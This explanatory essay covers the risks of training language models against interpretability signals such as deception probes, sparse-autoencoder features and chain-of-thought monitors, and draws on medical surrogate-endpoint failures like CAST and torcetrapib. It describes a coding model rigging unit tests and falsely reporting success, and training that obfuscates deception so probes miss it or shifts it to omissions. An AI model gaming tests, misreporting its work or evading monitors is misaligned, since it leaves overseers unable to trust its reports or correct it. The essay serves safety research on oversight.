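# Risks of training models to make their interpretability outputs look good

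## Interpretability signals and the ways training can act on them

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing, rather than judging it only by its answers. Some of its tools return a number or label, called an interpretability signal, such as a score for how deceptive an answer looks. Developers mostly use these signals to check a model after training, but they can also train the model on them by rewarding it when a signal improves. This makes it less clear what an improved signal means.

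Suppose a company trains a model to complete half-finished programs that come with automatic tests. The model sometimes rigs the tests and reports that the program works. The company has a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model while it writes its report to compute a deception score between 0 and 1. The average score on these tasks is 0.6. The company adds a penalty for high scores and trains for a week, and the average falls to 0.1. This drop could mean either that the model deceives less, or that it deceives just as often but its internals have shifted so that the probe no longer detects the deception, which is known as obfuscation.

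### How training changes a model

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. For ordinary text prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Each training step uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

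Language models are first trained to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides later training into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the reward need not be differentiable. Anything that outputs a number, including a probe, can therefore supply the reward.

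Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces during training. Clay and colleagues trained models to output a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at first, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour that had almost no probability at the start. A probe score also gives partial credit because it can change by hundredths, so training can lower it gradually even if no early answer scores very low.

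The rigged tests in the coding example are a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward by a shortcut that does not do what the designers wanted. In one real case, OpenAI gave an agent partly written code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks) pass. During training, the agent found two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments.

Developers usually put a brake on reinforcement learning, the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward. So the objective becomes

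maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training, π_ref a reference model (often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning), and β the price of moving away from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that the current model writes. In practice the charge falls token by token. If the model writes a token to which it now gives a probability of 50% and the reference model gave 5%, that token costs β times the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β.

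It is unclear how much protection the KL penalty provides. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty raised the learned reward a model could reach at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve the "gold" score, which stood in for true quality. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to reward-hack. The model's written reasoning matched its output only in the run without the KL penalty. This is one pair of runs, so it is only a warning. By definition, the penalty also depends only on changes in output probabilities, so it does not penalize a model whose internals change while its outputs stay the same.

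### Four kinds of signal

As the model processes a text, each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The activations differ from text to text, while the weights change only at training steps. For each token, each layer produces a long list of activations, which can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions.

To build a probe, researchers collect texts with labels (deceptive, honest), record the model's activations on each, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

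score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe measures how far h lies along the direction w. That direction was correlated with deception in the examples, but it may also have been correlated with a topic or a tone. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the model's output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. The usual next step is to push the activations along w and check whether behaviour changes. A systematic change strengthens the case that the model uses the quantity the probe measures.

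Deception probes can be accurate, at least on models not trained against them. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90% on the versions trained to reason. By repeatedly projecting out the directions they had already found, the team also identified many directions that encode deception, from 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in the larger ones. A probe with a single weight vector w reads only one direction, so if training removes the information from that direction, dozens of others may still carry it.

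Probes can find only concepts for which someone has labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known source of learned features, need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original activations from those entries. People, or another language model, then name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. The signal might be the strength of an entry named "deception". This strength is measured directly, but its connection with deception depends on the name being right. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which data set the example texts came from. The dictionary also fails to capture some of the information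 in the activations. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Information that the dictionary fails to rebuild has no entry and so produces no signal.

Feature attributions divide responsibility for an output among the input words or the model's internal components. Many methods use a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly. For the coding model, a developer might track how strongly the claim "the program works" depends on the test results. Unlike probes and features, attribution methods try to identify causes, but they often fail. A gradient is the slope at one point, so it can be a poor guide to larger changes, and Sharkey and colleagues cite gradient-based methods whose attributions turned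 out not to depend on the model at all. They also cite work in which an adversary could train a model to display any attribution map, which is a serious problem for a signal that might be used in training.

Finally, many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer, and a monitor (usually a second language model) can read it and flag problems such as a plan to rig the tests. The monitor measures the content of the text, but research has repeatedly found that chains of thought do not represent the computation behind the answer entirely faithfully. Sharkey and colleagues hesitate to count the method as interpretability because it makes no direct use of the model's internals. Even so, the monitor that OpenAI ran, with access to the agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs, was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the unit tests.

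### Routes from the signal into the model

The most direct route is to add the signal to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ · S

where S is the probe's score and λ sets its weight. A probe is a smooth function of the activations, and the activations are a smooth function of the model's weights, so the gradient passes through the probe and into the model. At every step, every one of the billions of weights then moves in whatever direction lowers the score, whether or not the model's answers change. No other route applies as much optimisation. A developer can keep the probe frozen, meaning unchanged throughout, or refit it every so often to the model's current activations, in which case the model trains against a moving detector.

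When the same probe is used as a reinforcement learning reward, it gives one number per answer and no gradient of its own, so the update can only favour some of the model's answers over others. This provides far less information per step than a gradient through the probe would, though a long run has many steps. It also matters which model's activations the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a model to correct its own false claims, using probes as the reward. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The model in training therefore could not raise its score just by changing its own activations. It had to write different text, which might be text that fools the probe.

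A signal can get into the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* would rule out such training altogether.

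Filtering is a gentler method, in which the developer runs the signal over candidate training data and drops whatever it flags. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an online essay, lists several versions: discard the samples that an outside classifier flags, ask the model itself which samples to discard, or train one model with no safeguards, filter its outputs and train a second model on the remainder. The signal only determines whether each sample is kept, so the flagged samples don't reinforce the flagged behaviour, but nothing trains the model against it. KL can measure the pressure here too. If the filter keeps a fraction p of the data, the KL divergence of the kept data from the original is log(1/p), which is about 0.1 when the worst tenth is dropped and 2.3 when only the best tenth is kept.

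A developer can also leave training alone and use the signal to choose among finished checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Picking the best of n independent samples shifts the distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports for answers drawn from one model. The same bound holds for models drawn from one training procedure, so the shift is at most 1.4 with ten candidates and 3.6 with a hundred. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the true shift can be very different from the formula's value, which many papers had treated as exact. Copies saved from a single run resemble each other, so choosing among them probably shifts the distribution even less.

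The least direct route is through people's decisions. A team trains a model, sees a deception score it dislikes, changes the data mix or the reward, and trains again until the score looks acceptable. Each round feeds very little information about the score back into training, and a person can at least ask why the score improved. But the effect accumulates over months, and because each attempt builds on the last, the bound for independent samples no longer applies. Something similar can happen without training. Wahi reports a production system in which one prompt revision raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

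Wahi shows why a smaller KL distance does not establish that a training method is safer. A large shift may leave the model where the evaluator is still accurate, while a small shift may reach an exploit that was already close by. If one in five finished checkpoints deceives in a way the probe misses, choosing the one with the lowest probe score out of ten has a good chance of selecting a deceptive checkpoint. KL distance is also an unreliable way to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning moved the model further in KL than best-of-n selection did for the same amount of optimisation.

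### The question in symbols

Let Z stand for the training intervention, with Z = 1 when the signal plays a part in training, by any of these routes, and Z = 0 for the same training without it. Let S be the signal as read after training, and T the target, the property that the signal is meant to indicate. For the coding model, S is the average deception score and T is the share of reports that deceive. The intervention has an effect on each:

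effect on S = E[S | Z = 1] − E[S | Z = 0]

effect on T = E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]

If the model deceives less, the effects on S and T are both negative, whereas under pure obfuscation the effect on S is negative and the effect on T is zero. Each effect is the difference from a model that had the same training without the signal, not from an earlier version of the model, because ordinary coding practice might have changed the score anyway.

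The question is whether we can infer Z's effect on T from its effect on S. Developers normally know that high scores correlate with deception, but only at Z = 0, in answers from a model that nobody trained on the signal. Medical researchers have had the same kind of evidence for drugs that improved a laboratory reading but harmed the patients who took them.

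## Drugs that improved a biomarker and harmed patients

In a drug trial, Z is the treatment, S is a biomarker and T is a clinical outcome. A biomarker is a measured characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure, blood cholesterol or bone density. A clinical outcome is how a patient feels, functions or survives. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a clinical outcome. Researchers measure the marker and expect the treatment's effect on it to reflect the treatment's effect on the patient.

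Trials use surrogates because clinical outcomes are slow to appear and often rare. Suppose 11% of untreated patients will die suddenly within three years, and a drug would prevent 30% of those deaths. The drug would save about three in every hundred patients, and a trial would have to follow thousands of people for years to distinguish this effect from chance. A day-long heart recording can show whether the drug steadies a patient's heartbeat. Smaller and shorter trials cost less and can get a useful drug to patients sooner. They also collect less information about side effects, so Fleming and Powers are not surprised that drugs approved on surrogates have more safety problems after they go on sale.

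### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The figures in that example come from the plan of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling heart attack survivors in June 1987. Many survivors have premature ventricular beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with these beats had a fourfold higher death rate. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats very effectively, and US regulators had approved the first two for serious arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms). Doctors hoped to prevent sudden deaths from arrhythmia, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats seemed sure to save lives. By the spring of 1989, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide,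 according to the manufacturers' estimate cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

The gap in this reasoning was visible at the time. Earlier trials of antiarrhythmic drugs had not shown that the drugs reduced deaths. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, did reduce deaths after a heart attack. But the trial's sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, acknowledges in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* that it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing extra beats. Maloney thought the benefit seemed unrelated to suppression.

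The investigators first looked for patients in whom the drugs reduced extra heartbeats. Eligible patients had at least six extra beats an hour, mild symptoms or none, and a heart that pumped less strongly than normal. Each took one or more of the three drugs, in random order and with no placebo, until one removed at least 80% of the extra beats and at least 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. Patients whose arrhythmia got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, did not enter the main trial. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had started this phase and 1,727 (75%) had responded and entered the main trial, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

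The trial then randomly assigned each of these patients to continue on the drug that had worked or take a matching placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. A drug had therefore already improved the marker in every patient, but only the treated group kept taking it. The planners were confident enough about the direction of the effect to propose a one-sided test, which can detect benefit but not harm. The independent safety board demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory threshold for harm, although DeMets and Friedman recall that its members did not expect to need that threshold.

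The board first saw results in September 1988, with the groups labelled only as Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The members decided that 22 events were too few to act on and chose not to learn which group was which. By April 1989, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the corresponding placebos. The board stopped both drugs, although only 15% of the expected events had occurred.

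In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 treated patients had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Seven of those treated patients and one on placebo survived, leaving 56 deaths against 25. On these figures the drugs slightly more than doubled the death rate, although Fleming and Powers write that they tripled it. Arrhythmia, which the drugs suppressed, accounted for 43 of the 63 events in the treated group and 16 of the 26 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were no more common on the drugs, so these less serious problems gave no warning of the deaths.

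Moricizine had looked slightly beneficial up to then, so the trial continued with that drug alone. This time the investigators included a placebo group in the first two weeks of screening. Seventeen patients died suddenly on moricizine during those two weeks, and three on placebo. Deaths during screening in the original trial had also seemed higher than expected, but that phase had no placebo group, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible.

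The CAST investigators admitted only patients in whom a drug had suppressed the extra beats, so the result can't be dismissed on the grounds that the drugs failed to do this. The *Preliminary report* says only that the drugs may be effective "initially", so suppression may have worn off in some patients. That could explain a lack of benefit, but hardly a doubling of deaths. The result is limited in scope, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that cardiologists have applied it too broadly, to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study.

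### Four more trials

In four other trials, the treatment improved the marker as intended, but patients did worse on at least one outcome that mattered. The table gives the figures for these trials and for CAST. HDL cholesterol is the cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein, and HbA1c is a blood measure of sugar control over the past few months.

| Trial and comparison | Patients and follow-up | Change in marker | Change in outcome |
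|---|---|---|---|
| CAST: encainide or flecainide v placebo | 1,498; mean 10 months | At least 80% fewer extra heartbeats on the drug during screening | Deaths and cardiac arrests: 63 of 755 v 26 of 743 |
| ILLUMINATE: torcetrapib plus atorvastatin v atorvastatin | 15,067; median 550 days | HDL cholesterol: +34.2 v +0.5 mg/dL | Major cardiovascular events: 6.2% v 5.0%. Deaths: 1.2% v 0.8% |
| Fluoride trial: sodium fluoride v placebo, both with calcium | 202; 4 years | Spinal bone density: 35% gain relative to placebo | New spinal fractures: 163 v 136 (not significant). Other fractures: 72 v 24 |
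| CHOIR: haemoglobin target of 13.5 v 11.3 g/dL | 1,432; median 16 months | Haemoglobin: +2.5 v +1.2 g/dL | Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure: 125 of 715 v 97 of 717 |
| ACCORD: HbA1c target below 6.0% v 7.0–7.9% | Over 10,000; 3.5 years | HbA1c: about 1 percentage point lower than under standard treatment | Deaths: 257 v 203. Major cardiovascular events: 352 v 371 (not significant) |

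Torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP. The case for it rested on both a correlation and a genetic discovery. People with high HDL have less coronary heart disease, and Rader (2007), in *Illuminating HDL*, traces the idea for CETP-blocking drugs to the discovery that some people in Japan had extremely high HDL because of an inherited lack of CETP. In the ILLUMINATE trial, patients at high cardiovascular risk first took atorvastatin, a statin, until their LDL cholesterol (the kind that raises the risk of heart disease) was below 100 mg/dL. They then continued it with either torcetrapib or a placebo. The trial was supposed to run for four and a half years, but the safety board recommended stopping it after a median of 550 days (American College of Cardiology, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*, 2010).

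By twelve months, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, so checking one marker against the other would have revealed no conflict. A third marker, systolic blood pressure, worsened, rising by 5.4 mm Hg on torcetrapib and 0.9 without it. The harm also extended beyond the heart. Rader counts 24 deaths from cancer on torcetrapib against 14 without it, and 9 deaths from infection against none. These numbers are small, and researchers disagreed about how far torcetrapib's side effects explained the deaths.

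Rader also points out that among patients taking torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose most had fewer major cardiovascular events. The harm appeared only in the comparison with patients who had not received the drug, so someone looking only at the treated patients would have concluded that raising HDL was working.

Sodium fluoride makes bone denser, which should help women with osteoporosis, whose bones are thin and fragile. The fluoride trial enrolled 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures. All took calcium, and half also took 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day. In the fluoride group, density rose in the spine and hip but fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mainly of hard outer bone. Only 135 women completed the trial, and the difference in spinal fractures could easily be chance. But the fluoride group had three times as many other fractures, which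 is much harder to attribute to chance.

In a later analysis, *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) grouped each year of observation by the woman's spinal bone density. The rate of spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 person-years as density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, but it was 52 in the group with the densest bones, which averaged 1.6. Density stopped being a good guide to fracture risk at the top of its range, which some women had reached through large gains. Riggs and colleagues thought that smaller doses might reduce spinal fractures moderately, but other trials give this idea little support. In *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed fluoride trials and concluded that the treatment did not reduce spinal fractures and that higher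 doses increased fractures elsewhere.

Chronic kidney disease often causes anaemia, a shortage of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in the blood. Observational studies and small trials had linked haemoglobin above 12 g/dL with fewer cardiovascular complications and deaths. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial, in which all patients received epoetin alfa, a drug that raises haemoglobin, and only the target level differed. The researchers expected the higher target to reduce deaths and complications, but the rate of these events was about a third higher in the higher-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in the two groups.

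CHOIR is weaker evidence than CAST. Doctors and patients knew which target had been assigned, 38% of patients withdrew early without having had an event, and neither death nor any other single component of the combined outcome differed significantly between the groups. But an earlier experiment, the Normal Hematocrit Trial, had a similar result. It compared high and standard doses of the same kind of drug in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease, using haematocrit, the share of blood volume taken up by red cells, as the marker. Across both groups combined, each ten-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death.

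Thomas Fleming, the biostatistician who wrote the 2012 paper with Powers, discussed this result in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose, which should have cut the death rate by at least 25%, but the death rate rose by 30%. Singh and colleagues describe the increase in deaths and heart attacks as not statistically significant, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but the predicted benefit clearly did not occur.

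A treatment can worsen patients' outcomes even though it improves a biomarker and better values of that biomarker are associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

ACCORD tested a treatment strategy instead of a single drug. Its hypothesis, according to *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, was that lowering HbA1c below 6.0% would reduce both atherosclerotic disease and deaths in people with type 2 diabetes and a high cardiovascular risk. The result is the least clear-cut of the five. Major cardiovascular events were slightly less common under intensive treatment, though the difference could be due to chance. Deaths were 22% more frequent, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%, which only just excludes no effect. Intensive treatment also caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Fleming and Powers still accept HbA1c as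 a validated surrogate for a different outcome, the long-term damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels.

### Markers that worked, and for which treatments

The evidence for blood pressure is better because it relates treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on cardiovascular events, a relationship that cannot be learned from a correlation among untreated patients. Fleming and Powers reproduce a graph from a June 2005 meeting of an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For each large trial of blood pressure treatment, it plots the difference in systolic pressure between the treatments against the odds ratio for major cardiovascular events. The more a treatment lowered pressure relative to its comparison, the fewer events its patients tended to have.

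That evidence required data from randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. The analyses covered several classes of drug separately, including diuretics, beta blockers, ACE inhibitors, calcium channel blockers and angiotensin receptor blockers, because each class might have side effects that a blood pressure reading would miss. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on stroke very well, its effects on heart attack and death less well, and its effect on heart failure poorly, so a developer who called blood pressure a valid surrogate without naming the outcome would be claiming too much.

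In the talk, Fleming cited a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early treatments for LDL cholesterol, including diet, fibrates, resins, hormones and lovastatin. These treatments lowered LDL by about 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not change. The more potent statins that followed lowered LDL by about 30%, and with these drugs the reduction did predict an effect on overall survival.

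By the time of the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers had good reason to expect that lowering LDL would help patients. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25% in patients who were already taking a statin, but more of them died than patients taking a statin alone. Researchers were using the same marker and laboratory test as before, but with a different drug. Fleming calls carrying a surrogate from one class of drugs to another "bridging", and he said that ideally he would validate each marker afresh for each class.

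In reply to an audience question, Fleming agreed that a marker would have more support if treatments with diverse mechanisms all gave the same result. But cholesterol had seemed to have that support until torcetrapib. A new treatment can always do something that none of the earlier ones did, so past agreement lowers the risk that it will improve the marker but harm patients, without removing that risk. How much the risk falls depends on how closely the new treatment resembles the earlier ones.

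In HIV, the useful marker has been viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Fleming thought that keeping viral load undetectable for a year would probably be a fairly reliable surrogate for preventing AIDS-related illness and death. He limited this to patients whose CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells HIV attacks, was below 150, meaning the virus had already badly damaged their immune systems. The 2012 paper makes a slightly weaker claim, classing large and lasting reductions in viral load, in some treatment settings, as "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", one step below a validated surrogate.

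A second marker in the same disease, the mother's CD4 count, was much less reliable. Fleming said that raising the count late in pregnancy with the immune-stimulating drug interleukin-2 has no effect on whether a woman passes HIV to her baby, even though women with higher counts are much less likely to do so. He and Powers would prefer to count infected babies, but the marker they recommend is a large fall in the mother's viral load on antiretroviral treatment that lasts through pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding.

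### How often surrogates and outcomes agree

The five trials in the table became famous because their results were shocking, so we can't use their 100% failure rate to estimate how often surrogates fail in general. That estimate would require a list of trials chosen without regard to their results, each with an effect on a marker and an effect on an outcome, and a rule for what counts as agreement between the two. The estimate would depend heavily on the rule. ACCORD would count as a failure if the outcome were death, and perhaps as a weak success if it were major cardiovascular events.

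The closest thing to such a list is an overview of all the large trials in one field, such as the blood pressure graph. Fleming described another overview, which combined 18 randomised trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. Treatments that delayed or prevented the cancer's return improved survival in proportion. But researchers tend to do these overviews when a marker already looks promising, so surrogates probably succeed more often in them than they do in general. Fleming concluded from the colon cancer result that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". The cancer's return is so close to death from cancer that measuring it saves only a little time over waiting to count deaths.

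Fleming and Powers also list 21 indirect measures that trials commonly use as their main endpoint. They rate 5 as validated surrogates for particular diseases and treatments, and 3 as reasonably likely to predict benefit, which may be enough for the FDA's accelerated approval route. The other 13, including haematocrit in kidney disease and CD4 count in HIV, are correlates that nobody has established as either. Fleming and Powers are critics of surrogates who chose these examples themselves, and a marker without established validity may still turn out to be valid. Still, the list suggests that trials often rely on markers whose validity nobody has shown.

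Many disagreements between marker and outcome are milder than the one in CAST. The clot-dissolving drug reteplase restored good blood flow an hour after treatment in 51% of heart attack patients, against 37% for alteplase. In a later trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% of those on reteplase and 7.22% of those on alteplase died within 30 days, so reteplase showed no improvement in survival but no clear increase in deaths either. In a Swedish trial, two whooping cough vaccines both worked, but the one that produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%.

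A drug can also help patients without improving the marker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have white blood cells that kill bacteria poorly, and they suffer repeated serious infections. When researchers planned a trial of gamma-interferon for these children, they considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint, partly because counting infections would require a longer trial, with half the children getting three placebo injections a week. They counted infections instead. The drug reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so a trial that relied on the marker would have led them to reject the drug.

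## How a signal can improve while its target does not

Gamma-interferon protected children without improving the marker, while encainide killed patients even though it improved the marker. The results differed because the treatment, the marker and the outcome were causally connected in different ways. Fleming and the statistician David DeMets diagrammed four possible arrangements in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1996. In each one, the treatment's effect on the marker is a poor guide to its effect on the outcome, and each has a rough counterpart in model training.

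### Four causal structures

A marker may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Interleukin-2 raises a pregnant woman's CD4 count but does not protect her baby from HIV. Fleming and Powers explain that the mother's viral load influences both her CD4 count and the baby's risk of infection, and the drug does not remove the virus.

A deception probe has the same problem if it measures something that accompanies deception without contributing to it. Suppose the deceptive reports among the labelled examples sounded more confident than the honest ones, and the direction w mostly tracks confidence. Training against the score could then produce a coding model that makes false claims of success just as often but words them more tentatively. The comparison is loose, because CD4 count and transmission share a biological cause, while confidence and deception may have been correlated only because of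 how the examples were collected. In that case the probe would fail on new tasks even if nobody trained against it.

A marker can be useful without being on the causal path between treatment and outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* points out that a surrogate may or may not lie on that path. Antiretroviral drugs attack the virus, so the CD4 count can rise as the risk to the baby falls. Likewise, a probe on a direction that the model never uses might track the effects of ordinary honesty training quite well, then fail once the developer adds the probe's score to the loss.

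Many diseases harm patients by several routes, and a treatment may block only the route that the marker measures. Of the two Swedish whooping cough vaccines, the one that produced the stronger response on two antibody measures prevented fewer cases. The more protective vaccine contained other antigens (bacterial components that the immune system responds to). Fleming and Powers think the responses to those antigens probably explain the difference, though the antibodies may also have lasted longer after one vaccine than the other.

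The coding model can also deceive in more than one way. It can falsely state that the program works, or it can describe the program accurately but leave out that it rigged the tests. A probe fitted only to false statements misses the omissions. Training on that probe might end the false statements, but this would help users less than the score suggests. A vaccine that misses a route of infection leaves that route as it was, whereas the coding model still earns reward for appearing to succeed, so omissions may become more common as false statements disappear.

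Even when a signal is on the causal path to the target, a change in it can come too late or be too small to improve the target. After an hour, reteplase had restored good blood flow in more heart attack patients than alteplase had, but it saved no more lives. Fleming and Powers found that in the earlier blood-flow trial, alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes, with good flow in 39% of patients against 27%. Nobody knew beforehand which time mattered for survival. A probe that reads only the last token of a report may likewise measure at the wrong point if what the model will claim is determined much earlier.

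A treatment can also help patients without changing the marker, as gamma-interferon did. Similarly, a developer might have to choose between two checkpoints, one of which has learned to admit failures through activations that the probe does not read. Because its score is no better than the other's, the developer may discard the more honest model. This mistake is unlikely when the score is part of the loss, because training then keeps changing the model until the score improves or improving it would worsen the rest of the loss too much. It matters mainly when developers use the signal to select or evaluate models.

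Finally, a treatment may act on the disease as intended but also do harm through a separate mechanism. Torcetrapib improved both cholesterol readings, but Fleming and Powers suspect that it also acted on the renin–angiotensin system, a hormone system that regulates blood pressure. They also attribute the CAST deaths to effects of this kind.

Suppose a penalty on the deception score makes the coding model less inclined to lie about tests it knows are rigged. The same updates might also weaken its internal record of whether the tests were rigged, since a false report is a lie only if the model knows it is false. Users could then receive more false reports, though fewer of them would be lies. A developer who measures only deception would miss this harm, and would have to measure false reports too, much as a trial that counts deaths includes those from every cause.

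### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it could happen even with surrogates that met the criteria statisticians had previously proposed.

A small equation is enough to produce it. Let higher values of both S and T be better, and let

T = 0.5S − 1.0Z

where Z is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else. An untreated person with S = 4 has T = 2, and one with S = 6 has T = 3. Now suppose the treatment raises S by 1. The same two people would have S = 5 and S = 7, and their outcomes would be 1.5 and 2.5. Each has a better marker and is half a point worse off:

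change in T = 0.5 × 1 − 1.0 = −0.5

Among treated people, each additional point of S is still associated with half a point more of T, just as among the untreated. The harm may not be visible when the groups are combined either. If half the people are treated, S and T remain positively correlated in the combined data whenever the standard deviation of S within each group exceeds 0.5.

The Normal Hematocrit Trial showed much the same pattern. Within each dose group, higher haematocrit went with fewer deaths, but the high dose had a poor result. Fleming and Powers attribute that result partly to blood clots, which a haematocrit reading does not measure.

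Whether the harm is fixed or grows with S also matters. In the equation it is fixed at 1.0, so a treatment that raised S by 3 would improve T by 0.5. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes a similar distinction for treatments with lethal side effects. Larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if the risk of dying from the treatment is independent of the surrogate, but they may bring no gain if the risk grows in proportion to the benefit. If the harm in the equation were instead 0.7 for every point by which the treatment raises S, each point would lower T by 0.2 on balance, and a stronger dose would lower it further.

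The same arithmetic applies to a probe. Suppose a coding model trained without the signal writes 100 reports, and 50 of them get high deception scores. Of those 50, 40 are deceptive, as are 10 of the 50 with low scores. A second model, trained on the score, also writes 100 reports. Only 10 get high scores, and all 10 are deceptive, but so are 45 of the other 90. High scores have become much rarer, yet the number of deceptive reports has risen from 50 to 55. A developer who tested the probe only on the second model's reports would find that those with high scores were still more likely to be deceptive, and might take that as a sign that the training had worked.

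In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele worked out what must be present for the paradox to occur. One possibility is a direct effect of the treatment that opposes its effect through the marker, like the −1.0Z in the equation. Another is confounding, where another factor influences both the marker and the outcome. Fleming and Powers describe how this might arise in cancer trials, where patients whose tumours shrink live longer than others. The shrinkage may have prolonged their lives, or it may only have identified patients who were stronger to begin with.

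VanderWeele's remaining possibility is that the treatment improves the marker in people whose health does not depend on it. Suppose a drug raises a marker by 2 points in 60 such patients and lowers it by 1 point in 40 patients whose health does depend on it. The average rises by 0.8, but nobody benefits. The same could easily happen with an average deception score. Training might lower the score a lot on easy programming tasks, where the model had no reason to lie, and raise it slightly on hard ones, where it had a reason to.

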